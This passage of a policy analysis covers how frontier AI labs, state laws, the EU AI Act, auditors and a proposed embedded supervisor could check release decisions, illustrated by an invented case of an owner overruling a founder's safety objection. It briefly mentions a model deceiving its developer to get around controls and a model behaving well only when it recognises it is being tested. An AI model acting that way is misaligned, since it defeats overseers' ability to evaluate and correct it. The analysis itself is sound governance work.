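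OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the SSC's contractual powers will survive a listing. The California memorandum already requires the Foundation's approval for most changes that would weaken its right to appoint directors. Investors may press for changes before they buy shares, but the Foundation can refuse those changes.

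### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta and Google DeepMind have no comparable trust or charity. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes through shares with ten votes each. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of its votes. Public investors cannot force either company to release a model, so in that narrow sense safety decisions at both are as protected from investors as those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

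| | Who chooses most directors | What outside investors can do | Who can stop a release for safety | Who can weaken that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | Remove up to a third of directors a year, with a two-thirds vote | Management, the company's board or the SSC | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | The LTBT | Vote on other matters, but never outvote the founders | Management or the board | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
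| Meta | Zuckerberg | Propose and protest | Zuckerberg and his executives | Zuckerberg |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its only owner | Vote at Alphabet, where Page and Brin have a majority | Google's executives | Alphabet's board and chief executive |

Meta's history shows that investors sometimes want more safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over harm to children, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings, The Straits Times reports. Zuckerberg's votes protected him from these calls for more caution. Some of the shareholders may have cared about children and others about the cost of a lawsuit, but both groups had reason to want the problem fixed sooner.

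A founder's veto is also quicker and clearer than a committee's. If Zuckerberg decides that a model is dangerous, he can stop it the same day. But nobody at Meta can stop a model that he wants to release, while the SSC can, at least on paper, block a release that its company's executives want.

### Is it worth insulating a board?

The main argument for insulating directors from investors is that investors do not bear most of the harm from a disaster. A shareholder can lose the price of the shares, but a dangerous model could injure millions of people who own none. Directors who can be dismissed for losing sales will find it hard to give those people enough weight, even if the law permits it. An insulated board can also make more credible promises to rivals and governments, because a bad quarter is less likely to change the directors' minds. Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted the SSC's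 delays is some evidence that such a body can become a normal part of a company's work.

Many insulated bodies lack technical expertise. Mowshowitz calls the LTBT "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the October trustees had backgrounds in health, security policy, economics and physics. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Such people know how to question experts, and drug companies like Narasimhan's have to prove their products safe before selling them, but they may still miss a flaw in a test that a specialist would notice. The SSC has more technical expertise, since Kolter and Christiano both do research in the field. A committee could also add expertise cheaply by hiring a small permanent staff, so that not every member would need to understand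 the tests.

It is harder to say why these particular people should decide. The trustees act for the benefit of humanity, but nobody outside Anthropic elected them and the rest of humanity cannot remove them. Shareholders are not representative of humanity either, so giving them the decision would not make it more democratic, but they can at least vote and sue. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so there is no obvious group who could complain if its trustees did nothing. Publishing the trustees' decisions would help. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC's two delay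 requests do not yet meet that standard, because nobody outside OpenAI can check what they achieved.

An insulated board also needs money to resist investors for long. Anthropic has enormous commitments, but Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand, nearly twice the purchases and leases due within twelve months, so its directors could probably afford a delay of several months without asking investors for money. OpenAI was still raising money in November 2026, and new investors can ask for changes to the structure before they invest.

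The Foundation's board can also give up the protection itself, because California's memorandum lets it decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, and the attorney general could go to court. But unless the boards change, nine of the eleven people deciding whether the Foundation should give up control of the company would also sit on the company's board.

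## Can governments, courts and auditors hold these decisions to account?

People inside OpenAI and Anthropic can weaken the safety bodies in their companies' charters, and many laboratories have no such body. A hypothetical case shows what outsiders could do. In 2027 a large company buys all the shares of a laboratory in California. In March 2028 it orders the laboratory to withdraw a model that has served customers for two years and to release a successor after three weeks of testing. The founder, who still runs the laboratory, objects in writing that the tests need ten weeks and that early results suggest the successor could help someone make a biological weapon, but the owner overrules her.

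Both models are large enough to fall under the laws discussed here, and the owner's group has revenue of $20 billion a year. The case is set in 2028 because Illinois does not require audits before then.

### Who would learn of the order?

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). It places the heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The final version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

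Under both laws, a large developer must publish its safety framework. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The public would get some idea of how the laboratory had tested the successor, but the report would not have to mention the founder's objection or the owner's order. Neither law requires a developer to report or explain withdrawing a model, so the owner could retire the old one without giving a reason.

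New York's law, like SB 53, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though both laws excuse a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. If the laboratory reported that its tests had found nothing worrying, the founder's memo would be good evidence against the laboratory. The laboratory could avoid this problem with a carefully worded report that some tests were still under way.

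Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, for example by releasing the successor after three weeks of testing when the framework requires ten. The owner could have the framework changed first, and the laboratory would then have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The laws, read literally, seem to let the laboratory change the framework on 1 March, release the model on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. A court might hold that the old framework applied until then, but neither law settles this.

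The owner might not need to change the company's safety framework to avoid being constrained by it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the frameworks often left unclear who could veto a decision. A company can easily comply with a promise to pause development "as appropriate". According to the assessment, it is also legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

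Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents, but overruling a founder does not count as one. The definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or altering its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so a similar attack would probably count only if it met the deception condition.

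California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours after they reasonably believe one has happened. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymous, combined information each year. Officials might therefore learn of a disaster involving the successor long before the public knew which model was responsible.

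New York may offer the most useful improvement for this case. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act. The statute lets the office consider further reporting and publication requirements, which could perhaps include making developers disclose when they release a model over a written safety objection.

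### Do the duties follow the model to its new owner?

The owner bought the laboratory's shares, so the laboratory is still the company that trained the model and keeps its duties. The sale may even add duties, because the $500 million threshold includes affiliates' revenue. A small laboratory can therefore become a "large frontier developer" when a rich company buys it.

A buyer's duties are less clear if it takes only the weights. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A buyer that only runs a model someone else trained does not clearly fit that definition. It might fit if it trained the model further, because the laws count the computing power used for both the original training and later changes. A buyer that trained a large enough successor would have duties for that successor. In a licence-and-hire deal, the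 duties for the old model stay with the start-up.

New York would at least find out about the change of owner. A large developer must file a statement with the state and renew it every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes hands. After a share purchase, the laboratory still owns the model, but it would probably have to file again because the list of the laboratory's owners has changed. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and former holders from the past five years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

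Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act has a similar rule, which requires filings to be renewed every year and after any transfer of a model's ownership, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Officials would learn from these filings who owned the laboratory, but the owner would not have to explain its plans for the model.

The EU AI Act places its duties on the provider, roughly the company that puts a model on the European market under its own name. A buyer that took the weights and sold the model under its own brand would normally become the provider. This rule works better for acquisitions than California's because it does not depend on who trained the model.

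### Could a regulator stop the release?

California and New York gave no official the power to approve or block a model, and Levi and colleagues describe no such power in Illinois. A state attorney general might ask a court for an order under broader business laws, but would first have to learn of the plan and find a breach of the law. A short test does not necessarily break the law.

The EU has stronger powers. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" of serious harm across the European market if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must test such a model, reduce its serious risks and report serious incidents. Most providers can show they comply by signing the act's Code of Practice and sending their safety frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office.

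The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. A provider that refuses risks a fine. But the provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the successor could reach customers before officials had examined it. The act also gives the Commission no obvious way to make the owner keep the old model running.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
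|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
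| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The US federal government can act faster than any of these regulators. In June 2026 its order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for every customer. A similar order could stop the successor if the founder's warning reached the right official in time. But the 2026 order targeted foreign users, and concern about foreign users would be an odd basis for withdrawing a model that could help an American make a weapon.

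The federal government may also try to weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress could override them or courts could strike them down. Illinois passed its act in July 2026 despite the administration's strong opposition.

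### What attorneys general and merger reviews can do

If the laboratory belongs to a charity, a state attorney general has more power and can sue directors who do not use the charity's assets for its stated purpose. A court may then undo a transaction, remove directors or order them to repay money.

If a charity had owned the invented laboratory before the 2027 sale, the attorney general could have examined whether the price was fair and whether the sale served the charity's purpose. California and Delaware used this kind of leverage to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured. If the new owner had made similar commitments in writing, the attorney general might be able to enforce them in March 2028. Without such commitments, an owner that had paid a fair price would probably owe the charity nothing more, and the attorney general could not object merely because the successor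 needed more testing.

Attorneys general also choose their cases. California's attorney general declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025, then reached his own agreement with the company six months later. An agreement can achieve more than a lawsuit because it can include detailed promises that no statute requires. But it depends on the company needing something from the state, as OpenAI did.

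Merger review takes place too early to help the founder, and it mainly concerns competition. In the United States, companies must notify the federal authorities of most large mergers and usually wait 30 days before completing them. The authorities can sue to block a merger that may substantially lessen competition. Safety can be part of that inquiry if, for example, two laboratories compete for hospitals' business by testing their models more thoroughly. But a buyer with a terrible safety record and no competing model might have little trouble. If the buyer is foreign, a separate national security review may also cover who could obtain the weights.

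Companies cannot count on avoiding merger review by not buying any shares, but a review may end only after staff have moved. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team and the accompanying licence as an acquisition. It reached that decision in September 2024, more than five months after the team had moved.

When the competition regulator cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection, its legal test did not include whether anyone left at Inflection could maintain Pi's safeguards. If it had found a threat to competition, it could have demanded a remedy, but only one that addressed competition. Requiring Microsoft to complete a set of safety tests would ordinarily have been outside its job.

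In the invented case, regulators might have approved the purchase a year before the owner gave its order. They can make a buyer promise to keep competing products available, which might incidentally keep an old model in service. But a buyer's later bad decision about safety gives them no reason to reopen an approved merger.

### Fines and lawsuits after the release

If a new model brings in $200 million a week, as assumed earlier, releasing the successor seven weeks early adds $1.4 billion in revenue. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than an hour of that extra revenue. In New York, fines for ten violations would total at most $28 million, or 2% of it. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, which is far more but still less than half of the $1.4 billion.

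A company that a court finds in breach of a safety law may lose customers as well as pay a fine. But only the attorney general can bring these cases in California and Illinois, and New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue. If the attorney general does not act, the founder cannot enforce the law herself.

People injured by the successor could sue the laboratory for negligence, but they would have to show that it had been careless and that the model had contributed to their injuries. The founder's memo could be damaging evidence because it would show that the laboratory knew about the danger. The memo might also help them sue the owner, which gave the order. The settlement with Character.AI and Google left open how much responsibility a larger company bears for a chatbot it did not run.

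Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a central risk. These suits are called *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 Delaware case. Shareholders must show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the risk, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Contaminated products had killed three people, and the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes later settled for $237.5 million.

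The invented laboratory's only shareholder is its owner, which will not sue over its own order. The founder cannot sue on the laboratory's behalf because she sold her shares. The owner's shareholders could sue the owner's directors, but if those directors had read the memo, discussed it and released the model anyway, they would probably win under the business judgement rule.

The directors would be more exposed to liability if they had knowingly let the laboratory break its published framework. Doing so is now illegal in California and New York, and directors are not allowed to break the law for profit. The risk of being sued may therefore deter directors more than the fines in the state laws. But any money from a *Caremark* claim would go to the company, and people harmed by the model would have to bring their own cases.

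*Musk v. Altman* shows how a claim about a company's mission can fail without a jury deciding whether it has merit. Musk gave OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020 and left its board in February 2018. He sued in a California court in February 2024 and in federal court that August. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had waited too long to sue. Deadlines for suing protect people from having to defend old decisions after memories have faded. But a company can drift from its mission over years, and a founder may not know which step starts the time limit.

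Even a victory for Musk would not have established whether OpenAI's models were safe, because the judge ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the trial. In February 2025, she had also doubted his claim that he would suffer irreparable harm unless she blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The founder in the invented case would face the same difficulty if she asked a court to stop the release. She would need a legal right of her own, such as a clause in the sale contract, and enough evidence to persuade a judge within days.

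The lawsuit still did a lot for public accountability by producing Ilya Sutskever's testimony, Mira Murati's account of what Altman told her about the safety board, and the messages in which Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI's new directors. No safety law would have required OpenAI to publish this material. The public learned of most of it more than two years after the events, so it helped people judge those involved but came too late to affect the decisions.

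### Auditors, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, which would have given the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

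The Illinois auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. In the audit report, the auditor must explain any failure to comply with the act and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If the laboratory's framework required ten weeks of testing and the laboratory stopped after three, a competent auditor should notice.

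But the audit might come months after the release. It would examine whether the laboratory had followed the law and had suitable internal controls, not whether the successor was safe. If the owner had properly changed the framework first, the auditor might find no breach. The developer also hires the auditor, although the act includes rules on conflicts of interest. *Who Can Say No?* recalls that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, and Andersen signed Enron's accounts before both firms collapsed.

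Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators access like an employee's, which could let them find out much sooner. In the invented laboratory, they could read the founder's memo and see the test results before the release. They might persuade the owner to wait, because a warning from outsiders who have seen the evidence is hard to dismiss. But they could not force the owner to wait, and a new owner could end their access unless a contract prevented it.

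The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If the owner had signed, the founder could take her memo to the board committee. The committee could advise the board to delay, but the accord would not legally oblige the board to follow that advice. A company that lied to customers about following the accord could still face legal action under ordinary laws against deception.

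| | Would they know before the release? | Could they stop it? | What could the owner do to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | Perhaps not | No | Choose another qualified auditor |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes, with full access | No | End the access, unless a contract prevents it |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Unclear | No | Abandon the accord |
| Proposed supervisor | Yes | Yes, for actions on an agreed list | Withdraw from the contract, until a law prevents it |

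### A supervisor who can stop a release

*Who Can Say No?*, by Rikard Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes the supervisor in the last row. It argues that outsiders who can only warn or publish do not control anything. The paper makes three proposals, and a laboratory could start on parts of them by itself.

One proposal is to name the person responsible for every important decision. Before acting, the laboratory would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anybody could still reverse it. Later it would add the outcome. The public would see a summary naming anyone who overrode a warning. The supervisor would see the whole record, including the objectors' names, so that junior employees could disagree without being publicly identified.

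In the invented case, the owner would have to answer the founder's memo in writing, and an executive would have to sign the answer. This might win her some extra weeks. But executives might then always choose the decision that is easiest to defend. The paper therefore recommends that reviewers judge how executives made a decision, not only how it turned out. Surgeons judged by their death rates, for example, may refuse to treat very sick patients. An owner could also have its lawyers write a polished answer to every objection and carry on as before.

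The supervisor proposed in the paper would be a team inside each laboratory with the same access as an employee and the power to stop certain actions. These could include starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting AI agents operate outside an isolated environment. Participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own supervisor directly. A concern would go to a senior person at the laboratory, then to its board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

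Such a supervisor could hold back the successor until the testers had finished. But the list of actions does not include retiring a model, so the owner could still withdraw the old model, leave customers without a replacement and blame the supervisor for the disruption. A better contract would require the owner to keep the old model running during a stop, unless that model was dangerous.

The remaining proposal is for laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. Building time runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Checking time is how long the independent team takes to complete a review that it defined in advance. Each laboratory would also publish a rule about which checks it had to finish before taking the next step.

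Suppose a new model is ready every eight weeks and one team needs ten weeks to review each of them. The second model waits two weeks for the team to finish reviewing the first, so it takes 12 weeks from readiness to approval. The fifth takes 18 weeks, and by the time it is approved two newer models are finished. The paper calls this backlog "review debt". A second team could clear it, so the two published times may sometimes show that a laboratory needs more reviewers rather than slower development. The times do not measure the quality of the reviews.

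The case for a supervisor rests largely on the example of banking. A bank supervisor can examine a bank from the inside, and a government or a levy on the industry pays for the work. The supervisor can start with a question, move to a warning or an order, and finally freeze a product or revoke the bank's licence. Banks take the questions seriously because an order may follow. Bank supervision began before it had legal backing. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel those that failed.

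New York's new AI office is part of the department that supervises the state's banks, so the comparison with bank supervision has some basis. But the office's powers over AI developers are mostly limited to collecting information and fines. The department's authority to inspect a bank's books does not allow it to stop an AI model.

Banking also gives reasons for doubt. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor may hesitate to take a drastic step because the harm from acting is immediate, while the disaster may never happen. AI developers release new models much faster than most banks change their business, and they can operate across many countries. A capable model might also behave well during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. AI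 researchers do not yet have a measure of danger that is as widely accepted as bank supervisors' measures of capital.

The owner in the invented case could also refuse to sign a contract, withdraw from it when the supervisor tried to stop the successor, or move the work to another country. The first laboratory to accept a supervisor might lose business to those that did not. The paper therefore suggests that the power to stop a release should take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, and that governments should eventually replace the contract with a law. Until then, it proposes only that laboratories publish their records, their two times and a map of who holds which powers.

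Nobody has tested these proposals together at a frontier developer. The paper acknowledges that the theories it draws on do not prove the measures would work, and that its fifty historical examples are illustrations. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if companies adopt the proposals. A developer could test part of the proposals on a small scale by giving outsiders the power to delay one release for a fixed period, then publishing how they used that power.

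A supervisor would also have to be able to decide against the founder. The founder may be right that the successor needs ten weeks of tests, or she may be attached to the old model and too worried by an early result. If the old model has a serious flaw that the successor fixes, waiting would leave customers exposed to that flaw for seven more weeks. The supervisor would need people who understood both models well enough to compare them, and most would probably have worked for the laboratory or one of its competitors.
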